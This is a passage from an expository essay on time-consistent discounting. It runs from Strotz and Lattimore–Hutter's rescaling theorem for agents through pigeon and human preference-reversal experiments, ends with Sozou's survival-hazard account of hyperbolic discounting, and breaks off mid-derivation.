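Suppose a smaller reward is due after t days and a larger one after t + 1. The agent waits for the larger reward if the smaller one is less than a critical fraction of it, and that fraction is d(t+1)/d(t). A day later both delays are one day shorter, and the critical fraction is d(t)/d(t−1). If the two fractions differ, an experimenter can choose rewards whose ratio lies between them, and the agent will reverse its preference. An agent that never reverses must therefore have the same critical fraction at every distance:

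d(t+1)/d(t) = d(t)/d(t−1) = … = d(1)/d(0)

An immediate reward has weight 1, so the last term is simply d(1). Call this number γ. Each extra day multiplies the weight by γ, and so

d(t) = γ^t

Conversely, with exponential weights, the critical fraction for rewards n days apart is γ^n no matter how far away they are, so the passage of time never changes the choice between them.

With hyperbolic weights and k = 1, the critical fraction is 5/6 when the smaller reward is four days away and 1/2 when it is immediate. Ten units are two-thirds of fifteen, which lies between these fractions, so the agent plans to wait for the fifteen units but takes the ten once they are available immediately.

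Strotz's proof concerns a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period. The best plan spreads consumption so that a little more on any date would add the same discounted satisfaction. When the person replans later, the discount function starts from the new date, and the old plan still meets this condition only if the discount weights fall at a constant proportional rate. Strotz called this the "harmony case" and illustrated it with a person deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. The person confirms the plan in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years is the same as it was in 1956.

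Strotz showed that the result holds no matter how satisfaction on one date depends on past or future consumption, as long as the present date enters only through the shift in the discount function. The result therefore covers a taste for variety like the wine drinker's. Strotz wrote that he had given no reason why anyone should have the special discount function that harmony requires, and he suspected that most people are born with one that overvalues the near future.

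### Weights that change with age

According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), almost all non-exponential discounting leads to inconsistent preferences over time. This is true for sliding discount functions, but not for the agent that counts its delays from Sunday. *Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent* (Drouhin, 2009) challenges the conventional reading of Strotz on this point and gives examples of hyperbolic discount functions that produce consistent plans.

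Lattimore and Hutter found the general condition. They let the agent use a different set of weights at every age, and write d(k,t) for the weight that it gives at step k of its life to a reward at step t. The agent is time consistent if, in every possible environment, the policies that are best by its weights at one age are also best by its weights at any other. They proved that this is so exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

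d(k,t) = α(k) · d(1,t)  for every t from k onward.

In other words, the agent may rescale all its remaining weights as it gets older, but it may not change their proportions.

One half of the proof is arithmetic. Multiplying all the remaining weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every available plan by that number, so the ranking of the plans stays the same. Weights on past steps do not matter, since the agent can no longer affect those rewards.

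For the other half, suppose that the weights at some age k are not a rescaling of the first ones. If no weights are zero, there are two future steps, t₁ and t₂, for which d(k,t₂)/d(k,t₁) differs from d(1,t₂)/d(1,t₁). Let r be the number halfway between these two ratios, and consider an environment in which the agent can have either r at step t₁ or 1 at step t₂. The agent should take r under one set of weights and 1 under the other, so it is inconsistent in at least this environment. If a step has zero weight at one age and positive weight at another, a choice between nothing and a reward of 1 at that step reveals the difference, because the agent is indifferent at the first age but not at the second.

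Applying this recipe to the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 gives the example of 10 and 15 units. A reward on Friday has 5/6 of the weight of a reward on Thursday when seen from Sunday, but 1/2 when seen from Thursday. The midpoint is 2/3, the ratio of 10 to 15.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), an earlier version of the work, uses a slightly different argument, starting with two rewards between which the agent is indifferent under its initial weights. A consistent agent must still be indifferent at age k, so the two ratios must be equal.

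Strotz's theorem follows as a special case. If the weights slide, the agent at age two gives step t+1 the same weight that it gave step t at age one, so d(2,t+1) = d(1,t). Consistency also requires d(2,t+1) = α(2) · d(1,t+1). Together, these equations make each age-one weight 1/α(2) times the one before it, so the weights are exponential with γ = 1/α(2).

Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proved a continuous-time counterpart. A person's plans for saving and spending are consistent if and only if the value of consumption is the product of one factor that depends on the date of decision and another that depends on the date of consumption. The first factor plays the role of α(k).

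Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, connect the condition to the recursion that reinforcement learning relies on. Write D(s,t) for the weight given on date s to a reward on date t, with immediate rewards weighted 1. The rescaling condition then becomes

D(s,t) = D(s,u) · D(u,t)

for any date u in between. An agent can discount from Friday to Thursday, then from Thursday to Sunday, and get the same answer as if it had discounted from Friday to Sunday directly. With γ = 0.8 this works, since 0.8 × 0.8⁴ = 0.8⁵. The sliding hyperbolic agent gets 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10 by the indirect route and 1/6 by the direct one. Ko and Huh combine the equation with the requirement that weights depend only on delay, and the exponential is again the only solution. If an agent keeps the equation but gives up dependence on delay alone, the recursion survives, although the best action in a given state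 may now depend on the date.

### What the condition allows

Some odd-looking discounting schemes are time consistent. For example, an agent with a fixed lifetime might give full weight to every reward up to step 100 and none to later ones. It uses the same weights for the same steps at every age, so α(k) is always 1 and its plans never change. The drawback, as Lattimore and Hutter note, is that someone has to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

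Power discounting, with d(k,t) = 1/t^β and β above 1, is also time-consistent. The weights depend on the agent's age when the reward arrives, not on how far away the reward is. With β = 2, an agent in its first step gives the next step 25% of the weight of the present one. This rises to 83% in its tenth step and 98% in its hundredth. The agent grows more patient as it ages but never overturns a plan, because the relative weights it gives any two future steps are the same from the start.

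Schemes of this kind depend on a starting date. Suppose two agents both give a reward the weight 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of days since the agent was switched on. On Thursday, the agent that started on Sunday waits for the 15 units, while the one that started that morning takes the 10. Both agents keep to their own plans. But if an engineer resets an agent's clock every morning, it becomes the sliding hyperbolic agent and starts to abandon its plans.

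A constant look-ahead window is time-inconsistent. Suppose an agent gives full weight to rewards in the present step and the next one, and none to later rewards. Step 3 then has weight 0 at age 1 and weight 1 at age 2, and no rescaling can turn 0 into 1. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) extended the AIXIjs simulation platform so that its agents can use any discount function, and reproduced several theoretical results in experiments with exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting.

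### The agent that always waits one more step

Lattimore and Hutter use the two-step window to show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. At each step, the agent can either collect a reward and earn nothing afterwards, or move on and earn nothing for that step. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, always rising but never reaching 1.

At the first step, the agent's window covers two options: taking 1/2 immediately, or moving on and taking 2/3 at the next step. It gives both steps full weight, so it moves on, intending to collect the 2/3. At the second step, the window has moved forward one step, and the agent now compares 2/3 with 3/4 and moves on again. At every later step it again plans to collect the next reward but then moves on, so it never earns anything.

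An exponential agent in the same environment always stops. With γ = 0.6 it takes the 1/2 at once, because the 2/3 is worth only 0.4 to it. With γ = 0.8 it values the 2/3 at 0.53 and the 3/4 at 0.48, so it plans to stop at the second step. When it gets there, it values the 2/3 at 0.67 and the 3/4 at 0.6, so it stops as planned. A more patient agent with γ = 0.9 waits for the 3/4.

The two-step agent reverses its preference in the opposite direction from temptation. At the first step, it prefers the reward of 2/3 to the reward of 3/4, which lies outside its window. A step later, it prefers the 3/4. It abandons the smaller-sooner reward for the larger-later one, and so it postpones endlessly. The agent is also naive, meaning it wrongly expects to keep to its present plan. An agent that could predict its next choice would have a reason to act differently.

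Not every inconsistent agent waits forever. The two-step agent does because it values a reward one step away as much as an immediate one. Under any sliding discount function with d(1) below 1, the agent discounts even a one-step delay, while the gain from waiting shrinks towards zero, so it eventually stops waiting. The hyperbolic agent with k = 1 takes the 1/2 immediately. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of window, but that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

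### Almost consistent weights

A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so even an exponential agent's weights will be slightly wrong. The theorem would have little practical use if any departure from its condition could lead to endless postponement. Lattimore and Hutter therefore proved a continuity theorem, which limits the damage that small departures can do.

They measure the damage as regret. Take the best plan by the agent's weights at age one, and compare its value with the value of what the agent actually does when it replans at every step. Both values use the weights from age one. They also measure how far the weights move between one age and the next, by adding up the absolute changes over all the steps still to come:

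Δ(k,k+1) = |d(k,k+1) − d(k+1,k+1)| + |d(k,k+2) − d(k+1,k+2)| + …

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

ε + Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,3) + … + Δ(t−1,t)

where t is a step so late that, by the first weights, the agent can expect no more than ε from then on.

The proof bounds the loss measured at each age in terms of the loss measured at the next. At step 2 the agent switches to the plan that is best under its new weights. This switch cannot reduce value under the new weights, and it can reduce value under the old weights only to the extent that the two sets differ, which is at most Δ(1,2). So the loss measured at age one is at most Δ(1,2) plus the loss measured at age two. Repeating the step up to t gives the bound.

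One application is to an agent that discounts consistently but can calculate only N steps ahead. Each time it moves forward, it sees one new step, and the distance between successive sets of weights is the weight of that step. The regret can't exceed the total weight of everything beyond the original cut-off. With γ = 0.8 and a 20-step view, that total is about 0.06, while the maximum total discounted reward is 5. A short view therefore does little harm if the agent would have given little weight to what lies beyond it.

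The theorem gives no useful bound for the agent with the two-step window. Every move brings a new step into the window at full weight, so each distance is 1. Nothing beyond the second step counts at age one, and the bound comes to 2, the most any plan could be worth to the agent. The agent's actual regret is 2/3.

The guarantee also depends on the sum of the changes, so many small changes can still make it weak. If the weights move by 0.01 between successive ages and the agent cares about 100 steps, the bound is about 1. Lattimore and Hutter constructed cases in which the regret almost reaches the bound, so a better proof could not remove this weakness in general. The weights must also be on a common scale before they are compared. An exponential agent that resets the weight of the present to 1 at each step is consistent, but the distance between its successive sets of weights is 1 until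 the rescaling is undone.

Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, prove a related result that starts from choices instead of weights. They consider the factor by which an experimenter would have to adjust a reward to make an agent's choices stationary. Seen from Sunday, the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 is indifferent between 10 units on Thursday and 12 on Friday. If it were stationary, it would also be indifferent between 10 units immediately and 12 the next day, but it would want 20 the next day instead of 12. The factor is therefore 20/12, or about 1.67. If the factor always stays between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε, then some exponential curve γ^t satisfies |log(d(t)/γ^t)| ≤ ε at every delay t, where d(t) is the agent's discount function. For ε = 0.05, the two curves never differ by more than about 5%.

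The hyperbola does not meet that condition for any ε. For two delays of ten days each, the factor is already 5.8, and it grows as the delays lengthen. An exponential curve can follow a hyperbola closely over a short range of delays, but any exponential with γ < 1 falls far below the hyperbola over a long enough range. Experimenters therefore need choices that span a wide range of delays to tell the two apart.

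## What preference reversals in animals and people show

Food loses much of its value to pigeons when it is delayed by even a few seconds. According to *Reassessing intertemporal choice*, one analysis of a standard experiment estimated that food lost 75% of its value to pigeons in the first second of waiting. On a hyperbolic curve, that means k = 3 per second, which leaves 1/37 of the value after 12 seconds. Mazur and Biondi (2009), in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, concluded that value may fall four or five times more slowly for rats. Researchers can therefore measure a large part of an animal's discount curve in trials of a minute or less.

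### Pigeons that switch as the food draws nearer

In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave six hungry pigeons a choice between two keys. Pecking the green key gave two seconds of access to grain after a delay of D seconds, and pecking the white key gave four seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds, so choosing the smaller reward saved no time. The experimenters held D constant until the birds' choices settled, then changed it, and repeated this over 320 sessions in 11 months.

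All six birds preferred the smaller reward when D was almost zero and chose the larger one on most or all trials at longer delays. An exponential discounter would have preferred the same key at every D. If four seconds of feeding is worth twice as much as two, a hyperbolic discounter should switch to the larger reward when D passes 4 − 1/k seconds, which is below four seconds for any k. The birds switched somewhere between 0.01 and 8 seconds, so the experiment confirms the predicted direction of the switch better than the predicted delay. When D returned to almost zero, four birds went back to the smaller reward, but two kept choosing the larger one.

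Ainslie (1974) had already tested whether pigeons would act in advance to remove a temptation. A pigeon got a small amount of food immediately if it pecked a key, and a larger amount later if it did not. Most birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of a different colour, which was available earlier in the trial and prevented the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten birds pecked it consistently, and so made themselves wait for the larger reward. They stopped when it no longer removed the temptation, so they were not pecking it for its own sake. An exponential discounter would have no reason to peck such a key. Ainslie (2015) notes that rats can learn similar tactics.

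In a related 1972 experiment by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green, pigeons chose between two options that began with the same delay. The first led to a choice between a small immediate reward and a large delayed one, and the second led only to the large delayed reward. When the initial delay was short, the birds took the first option and then picked the small reward. When it was long, they took the second.

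Pigeons also put off work. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes an experiment by James Mazur in which birds chose between making five pecks after 6 seconds and making more after 20 seconds. They accepted up to 30 pecks to delay the work by 14 seconds. In Mazur (1996), *Procrastination by pigeons*, some birds chose the later task even when it was at least four times larger. This shows that delay steeply reduces how much work counts in a choice, as it does for rewards, although steep exponential discounting could also produce this choice.

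Animals' preference reversals could also come from a mistake about time, rather than from caring less about the future as such. According to *Reassessing intertemporal choice*, animals' choices in these experiments depend almost entirely on the wait before the food and hardly at all on the wait after it. In one experiment, impulsive pigeons got only 34.6% of the food they could have had. Ainslie's original formula, size divided by delay, is also the amount of food per second of waiting. A bird that maximised this rate and ignored the time after feeding would make the same choices as a hyperbolic discounter, including the reversals.

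### Asking once and asking twice

Green and colleagues (1994) and Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein (1995) reported preference reversals in people. Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, illustrate the finding with someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A hyperbolic discounter with k above 0.1 per day makes both choices. An exponential discounter who took the $100 today would also prefer the $100 in 30 days, and would value that payment at less than $6 today.

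Ainslie reports that people regularly reversed their preferences when the reward was relief from a loud noise, or when it was money delayed by weeks, months or years. They did not reverse them when experimenters handed out small amounts of money during a single session.

In a static test, researchers ask a person about several delays on one day. This can show that preferences are not stationary, meaning that adding the same delay to both options changes the choice. In a dynamic test, researchers ask the same person about the same dated payments again once those dates are closer. Only the second answer can show that the person has abandoned a plan. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024) point out in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark* that researchers usually infer inconsistency from static tests alone, and so assume time invariance.

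The pigeon experiments differ in this respect too. Ainslie and Herrnstein's birds chose only once in each trial, so the experiment compared trials with different delays. Returning to the first delay partly checked whether the birds themselves had changed, and two had. In the experiments with an early key or two paths, the birds faced the same food at two points within a trial, which comes closer to a dynamic test.

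### Halevy's students

Halevy ran both tests on the same people, first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They already attended a weekly tutorial, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort, and they had good reason to trust that it would come.

In the main lists, each student chose between $100 and a payment a week later that ranged from $99 to $110 in steps of $1. The point at which a student switched to the later payment showed how much they wanted for waiting a week. The first list offered the $100 immediately, and the second offered it in four weeks. Four weeks later, the students filled in a third list with the same two payment dates as the second, so the $100 was now available immediately. Similar lists offered $10 in place of $100.

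A coin toss decided whether Halevy paid according to the second list or the third, so students had a reason to answer both honestly. Halevy paid only a few students in each tutorial from the $100 lists and the rest from the $10 lists.

The table shows how the 117 students in the main analysis answered the $100 lists. Because the lists moved in steps of $1, Halevy counted the answers in two ways. The strict count treats any difference between switching points as a change of preference, while the tolerant count ignores differences of up to $1.

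| Pattern of answers | Strict count | Tolerant count |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, time invariant and time consistent | 41 | 56 |
| Time consistent only | 15 | 14 |
| Stationary only | 25 | 24 |
| Time invariant only | 12 | 11 |
| None of the three | 24 | 12 |

The strict count classed 56 students (48%) as time consistent, and the tolerant count classed 70 (60%) as time consistent. Of the inconsistent students, 25 of 61 had stationary preferences on the strict count and 24 of 47 on the tolerant count. A static test would have classed these students as consistent, because the amount they wanted for waiting a week changed only between the two sessions.

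A sliding hyperbolic discounter would give the same answers on both dates but be less patient when the money is immediate, which places them in the fourth row. Only three of the 117 students fitted this description. The others in that row were more patient about immediate payments than distant ones. If the analysis includes students whose answers also changed for other reasons, 37 of the 61 inconsistent students shifted toward the earlier payment, which is not significantly more than half.

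Halevy worried that some students might have matched their two answers as a hedge against the coin toss. In a second experiment, with 59 students and a gap of five weeks, he did not tell them that they would choose again, and he paid them only for the later choice. The results were similar, with 42% time consistent on the strict count and 56% on the tolerant one.

Many of the students whose answers were stationary but inconsistent may have been short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on at least one of the $100 lists, and only four of those gave the same answers on both dates. A student who unexpectedly has to pay rent has new information, and changing a plan in response is not self-conflict by the definition used here. But a lack of cash does not explain every case. Without those 25 students, 15 of the 53 with stationary preferences were still inconsistent.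 Those 15 students' discount rates may have drifted, or they may have answered somewhat at random.

These results are evidence against treating the curve's shape as the main cause of broken plans, but some people may still discount hyperbolically. The lists covered only a one-week delay and premiums of up to 10%, so they could not measure the impatience of anyone who wanted a larger premium to wait.

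### Vouchers in Nigeria and kroner in Denmark

Janssens and colleagues ran a similar test in rural Nigeria with 240 people, who were poorer than Halevy's students and had less access to credit. Each participant divided vouchers between an earlier date and a later one, and a voucher was worth at least as much on the later date. In the first round, participants made one division between the next day and a month ahead, and another between two and three months ahead. Two months later, they again divided vouchers between the next day and a month ahead, which were now the same calendar dates as in the second division of the first round.

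A hyperbolic discounter should violate both time consistency and stationarity. In this experiment, 43.4% of participants violated time consistency, but only 24.2% violated both. Of those who violated both, nearly half made one change towards earlier payment and one towards later payment, a combination that a stable hyperbolic curve cannot produce.

People who were inconsistent but had stationary preferences had less access to informal credit than the other participants and lost more wealth between the two rounds. Janssens and colleagues conclude that money problems caused some of the broken plans. Their explanation matches Halevy's, but they could test it against detailed data on each household's finances.

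Harrison and colleagues studied a representative sample of Danish adults. In 2009, 413 people chose between payments two weeks to a year apart, with annual interest rates from 5% to 50%. In 2010, 182 of them faced the same kinds of choices again. The analysis allowed for possible differences between people who came back and those who did not, and for differences in how much people valued additional money.

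In the first round, the average estimate of β was 1.002, which means essentially no extra penalty on delayed payments, so the researchers could not reject exponential discounting for the population as a whole. A static test would have shown no sign of conflict. But the average annual discount rate fell from 10.9% in the first round to 7.5% in the second, and the researchers rejected both stable discounting and time consistency.

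The Danes also became more patient, whereas Ainslie's theory was meant to explain why people give in to temptation. At the average discount rate from 2009, a person would plan to take an earlier payment in 2010 over a later one that offered 9% annual interest, but at the average rate from 2010, they would abandon that plan and wait.

Other studies that questioned people more than once also found little support for hyperbolic discounting. Halevy reports that Daniel Read and colleagues found no evidence of it in 2012, and that Xavier Giné and colleagues found only limited evidence in a field study in Malawi.

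### Looking for the reversal zone

If the hyperbola is more than a loose description, a person's discount rate should predict which choices they will reverse. Glautier and colleagues (2022) tested this in *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, a registered report, for which researchers submit their design and planned analysis for review before collecting data.

They first allowed for another possible source of reversals. People usually discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, which can produce reversals even with exponential curves. Suppose an agent discounts the 10 units from the earlier examples with γ = 0.6 and the 15 units with γ = 0.65. When the smaller reward is immediate, the agent values the two at 10 and 9.75 and takes the 10. A day earlier, it values them at 6 and 6.34, so it plans to wait for the 15. Strotz's theorem does not exclude this case, because it assumes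 one discount function for rewards of every size. A reversal alone therefore cannot show that the curve is hyperbolic.

The participants answered 160 questions about hypothetical payments of £820 and £1,000, and the researchers estimated a separate discount rate for each amount. They then used the hyperbolic model to write three new pairs of questions for each person. In each pair, the person chose between £820 and £1,000 with both payments delayed, and again with the £820 available immediately. The model predicted that the person would wait in both choices of one pair, take the smaller payment in both choices of another, and reverse their preference in the third. The researchers wrote three more pairs using the exponential model with two rates.

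The 107 participants in the final analysis behaved as expected when the models predicted they would always wait or never wait. But in the pairs where either model predicted a reversal, the vast majority chose the £820 both times. In 2010, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher had found a similar result when they delayed both payments by 60 days. Most participants did not change their choices, even where the hyperbolic model predicted they would, and those who did were as likely to switch in one direction as the other.

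Because participants waited at short delays and took the smaller payment at long ones, Glautier and colleagues think reversals may have occurred at delays between those they tested. They estimated the discount rates from delays that averaged about four months, but the later questions used delays that averaged more than four years. They also excluded many people, including 84 whose estimated rates did not allow the exponential model to predict a reversal.

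The evidence on the shape of the curve was mixed. The hyperbolic model predicted the new answers better for 75 of the 107 participants. When the researchers fitted the models to all the answers together, an exponential curve with a single rate fit much better overall, although a hyperbola best described slightly more individuals. The study leaves open whether people reverse their preferences, but it weakens the claim that a fitted k can predict where the reversal will occur.

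### Hyperbolic answers without any delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, propose that much of the hyperbolic pattern comes from the difficulty of the calculation. They asked people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments, such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% each time. The immediate payment has a correct value, about $30.60 in this example, and a person who gives any other answer may lose money.

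People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. For example, someone might value $50 at $44 after one round of shrinking, when it is actually worth $48, and at $33 after twelve rounds. That is a loss of 12% in the first round but an average of only about 3.4% per round over all twelve. An economist who mistook the rounds for months would conclude that this person discounts hyperbolically, when the person has just taken too little account of the number of rounds.

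The 500 participants did both kinds of task in random order. In the choices about real delays, the annual discount rate implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. With shrinking payments, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 additional rounds, which is 86% as much. Fitting the beta-delta formula to the answers about shrinking payments gave a β of 0.85, which would normally count as clear evidence of a bias towards the present.

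People who valued a shrinking payment less than others did also tended to value the matching delayed payment less. The correlation was 0.34, which leaves most of the variation unexplained, but Enke and colleagues note that it is about as high as the correlation between people's answers to identical questions asked several months apart.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, participants said how sure they were of their valuations. As the delay grew from about a month to seven years, the implied annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 in answers they doubted, but only by a factor of 2 in answers they were certain of. In the other, answers became more hyperbolic when the researchers wrote the payments or dates as arithmetic problems and imposed a time limit.

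These findings undermine a common way of measuring the discount curve. But the questions that produced the hyperbolic pattern mainly varied the time between two payments, while a preference reversal depends on how far away both payments are. Enke and colleagues tested the effect of that distance separately by moving both payments four or six months into the future. The implied annual discount rate fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, as Ainslie's theory predicts. With shrinking payments, the corresponding change raised the rate by 3.8 points. The fall was no larger among people who were unsure of their answers, or when the questions were harder.

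Miscalculation therefore doesn't seem to explain the small effect that remains, which Enke and colleagues describe as much weaker than the bias researchers would infer from the whole curve. Because the test was static, the effect shows that preferences are not stationary, but not that people later abandon their plans.

### What a defender of Ainslie can answer

Ainslie could accept that many people miscalculate, because his theory is about preferences that persist after reflection. People would presumably correct their mistakes about shrinking payments once they saw the right answer. Experiments with lists of payments may therefore be weak evidence about a craving for a cigarette that remains after the smoker has thought through all the consequences.

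Money is also a poor substitute for the rewards that tempt people. Someone who receives $100 today can spend it later, and someone waiting for $110 may be able to borrow until it arrives. Relief from noise has to be enjoyed when it comes, and Ainslie points out that people reversed their preferences for it even when they did not for small sums of money. Ned Augenblick and colleagues likewise found that people were inconsistent over time about when to do unpleasant work, but not about when to receive money.

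Halevy doubts that comparison because participants in the work experiment made their first decisions in a laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed as well as the date. In a follow-up that compared separate groups, early and late decisions about work differed significantly only at high interest rates. The problem of calculation also arises with consumption rewards. Enke and colleagues repeated part of their study with real food-delivery vouchers, each valid for one week, and again found a stronger hyperbolic pattern among people who doubted their answers. But moving both dates into the future still lowered the implied discount rate by about 4 percentage points.

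Preference reversals in pigeons are harder to explain by cash shortages or difficult arithmetic than those in people. Pigeons do not use money or read descriptions of payment plans, and they experience the same delays hundreds of times before the experimenter records their settled preference. They may still misjudge time.

*Commitment using punishment* (1996) reports an experiment that comes close to a dynamic test. Pigeons could choose a path on which they were punished for taking the smaller-sooner reward, and they chose it more often as the delays grew longer. Unlike the birds in the earlier experiments, they could still take the smaller reward after choosing this path, and occasionally they did, despite the punishment. A bird that had intended to take the smaller reward all along would have done better on the other path.

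## Uncertain survival and hyperbolic discounting without conflict

Ainslie treats the hyperbolic curve as a basic fact about how animals and people value delayed rewards. In 1998 Peter Sozou derived the same curve for an agent that has no dislike of waiting. The agent discounts later rewards only because it may not survive to collect them, and it does not know how high that risk is. It can give exactly the same answers about its preferences on a single day as an agent in conflict with itself, but it keeps to its plans.

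### From danger to a discount curve

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), give the example of a blackbird waiting by a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat everything. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that this happens, given that it has not happened yet. If it is a constant λ, the chance that the berries are still there after t days is

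s(t) = e^(−λt)

The bird should value the berries at their size times this chance, which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). A γ of 0.8 corresponds to a hazard of about 0.22 per day.

This assumes that the bird knows λ. If it does not, it has to average over the possible values. Suppose half of all bushes are safe, with a 90% chance of lasting through any given day, and half are dangerous, with a 10% chance. A bush picked at random has a 50% chance of lasting one day and a 41% chance of lasting two. Waiting one day therefore halves the expected value of the berries, but waiting a second day removes only 18% of what is left, because most bushes that last through the first day are safe ones. The average discount rate falls with delay even though the hazard of each bush is constant.

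Sozou's agent considers every possible hazard from zero upwards. Its prior, meaning its belief before it has any evidence, is an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes low hazards more likely than high ones:

p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

In the derivation as Fedus and colleagues present it, the agent's chance of surviving to time t is the average of e^(−λt) over this prior:

s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

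The integral of e^(−aλ) from zero to infinity is 1/a. Here a is 1/k + t, so

s(t) = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. The constant k is now the hazard that the agent expects at the start.

Other priors over the hazard rate give other discount functions. If the agent thinks all hazard rates between 0 and k are equally likely, its discount function is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). A gamma prior, which includes the exponential prior as a special case, gives (1 + mt/n)^(−n), where m is the mean hazard rate and a larger n means a more confident belief. Tannira and Bettencourt note that this function is a hyperbola when n = 1 and approaches exponential discounting as n grows.

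### What an agent learns by surviving

Agents that face high hazards rarely last long, so an agent that is still alive after t days should lower its estimate. By Bayes's rule, it multiplies the prior probability of each λ by e^(−λt), the chance of surviving that long at that hazard. The result is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + t)). This is another exponential distribution, and its mean is

k/(1+kt)

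With k = 1, the expected hazard falls from 1 per day at the start to 1/2 after one day and 1/5 after four. The table applies this to an agent that starts on Sunday and faces a choice between 10 units on Thursday and 15 on Friday. The last column shows an agent that restarts the curve with k = 1 every day.

| Day | Learner's k | Learner: 10 units against 15 | Restarting agent: 10 units against 15 |
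|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 1 | 2 against 2.5 | 2 against 2.5 |
| Tuesday | 1/3 | 6 against 7.5 | 3.3 against 3.75 |
| Wednesday | 1/4 | 8 against 10 | 5 against 5 |
| Thursday | 1/5 | 10 against 12.5 | 10 against 7.5 |

The learner always values the larger reward 25% more than the smaller one, so it waits as planned. The restarting agent takes the 10 units on Thursday.

The same holds for any pair of rewards. After surviving s days, the learner gives a reward u days further on the weight

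1/(1 + ku/(1+ks)) = (1+ks)/(1+ks+ku) = d(s+u)/d(s)

The agent has divided all its original weights by the same number, d(s), which the rescaling theorem permits. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) builds this adjustment into a learning agent. At time t, the agent weights a reward at a later time τ by the probability of surviving to τ, given that it has survived to t. Its best action can therefore depend on how long it has survived as well as on its current state.

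The learner's weights are the same as those of the earlier agent that always counted delays from Sunday. The learner began gathering evidence about the hazard on Sunday, which gives a reason for a starting day that seemed arbitrary in the earlier example. An agent that restarts the curve each morning ignores what it has learned since Sunday.

*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) extends the result to agents that also dislike waiting. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule is time consistent if and only if it discounts time itself exponentially, whatever pattern the hazard follows. Two agents with the same overall discount curve on Sunday may therefore behave differently later, because one has a hyperbolic belief about survival and the other has a hyperbolic dislike of delay.

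One of Halevy's examples, in which some promises are empty and the rest are always kept, shows that the beta-delta formula has the same ambiguity. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a promise is empty and discounts by δ = 0.9 per day. On Sunday it values the 10 units at 4.6 and the 15 at 6.2, just like the beta-delta agent with β = 0.7. On Thursday the person who promised both rewards produces the 10 units. The agent concludes that the promises are good, values Friday's 15 units at 13.5 and waits. An agent with a permanent β of 0.7 values the 15 units at 9.45 and takes the 10.

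### Telling the two agents apart

On Sunday, the learner and the restarting agent both prefer an immediate 10 units to 15 on Monday, and both plan to wait for Friday's 15. No questions asked that day can distinguish the two agents. *The anatomy of choice* similarly warns that fitting a discount parameter to someone's choices does not reveal which beliefs produced them.

The simplest test is to ask again on Thursday about the same two rewards. The learner still wants the 15 units, while the restarting agent wants the 10. In Halevy's terms, the learner is time consistent but neither stationary nor time invariant. More of the Canadian students fitted that description than answered like a sliding hyperbolic discounter, but those who fitted it could include people whose impatience changed in some other way. The Danish adults became more patient over a year, as a learner would, but their first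 answers showed no sign of a falling discount rate, which a learner should also have.

An experimenter could also offer on Sunday to withdraw the 10-unit option for a fee. The learner would refuse, because it expects to wait anyway. A restarting agent that foresaw its own switch would pay. Refusal would not show which kind of agent is refusing, since a naive restarting agent also expects to wait.

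Changing the evidence about danger would be more revealing. If the experimenter convinced a learner that the hazard was exactly 0.22 per day, it would begin to discount exponentially, with γ = 0.8. An agent whose discount curve came from a dislike of delay would have no reason to change.

Measuring k again after several uneventful days is less reliable. If the danger is the agent's own death, a learner's k should fall from 1 to 1/5 by Thursday, whatever the new rewards are. But if a stranger makes a new promise on Thursday, the learner may have learned little about it from Sunday's promise. It could reasonably start again with k = 1 and take 10 units now over 15 tomorrow. This would not be a preference reversal, because the learner is choosing between a different pair of options.

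### When a reward may arrive early

Dasgupta and Maskin object that Sozou's model does not explain why people change their minds. They write that it "predicts just the opposite", because a falling hazard should make the agent more determined to wait. In the example, the larger reward's lead grows from 0.5 units to 2.5, but the ratio between the two rewards' values stays the same. On Sunday the agent has already allowed for the lower hazard it will expect if it reaches Thursday, so the model predicts no switch in either direction.

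Their own model does produce one. The agent is uncertain about when a reward will arrive, as well as whether it will survive until then. Suppose the blackbird can watch only one bush at a time. The raspberries are worth 10 units and should ripen on day 4, while the blackberries are worth 15 and should ripen on day 5. Fruit may also ripen early, with a probability q for each day before the due date, as judged from the start. If the crows' hazard rate is r, a bush with fruit worth V, due at time T, is worth

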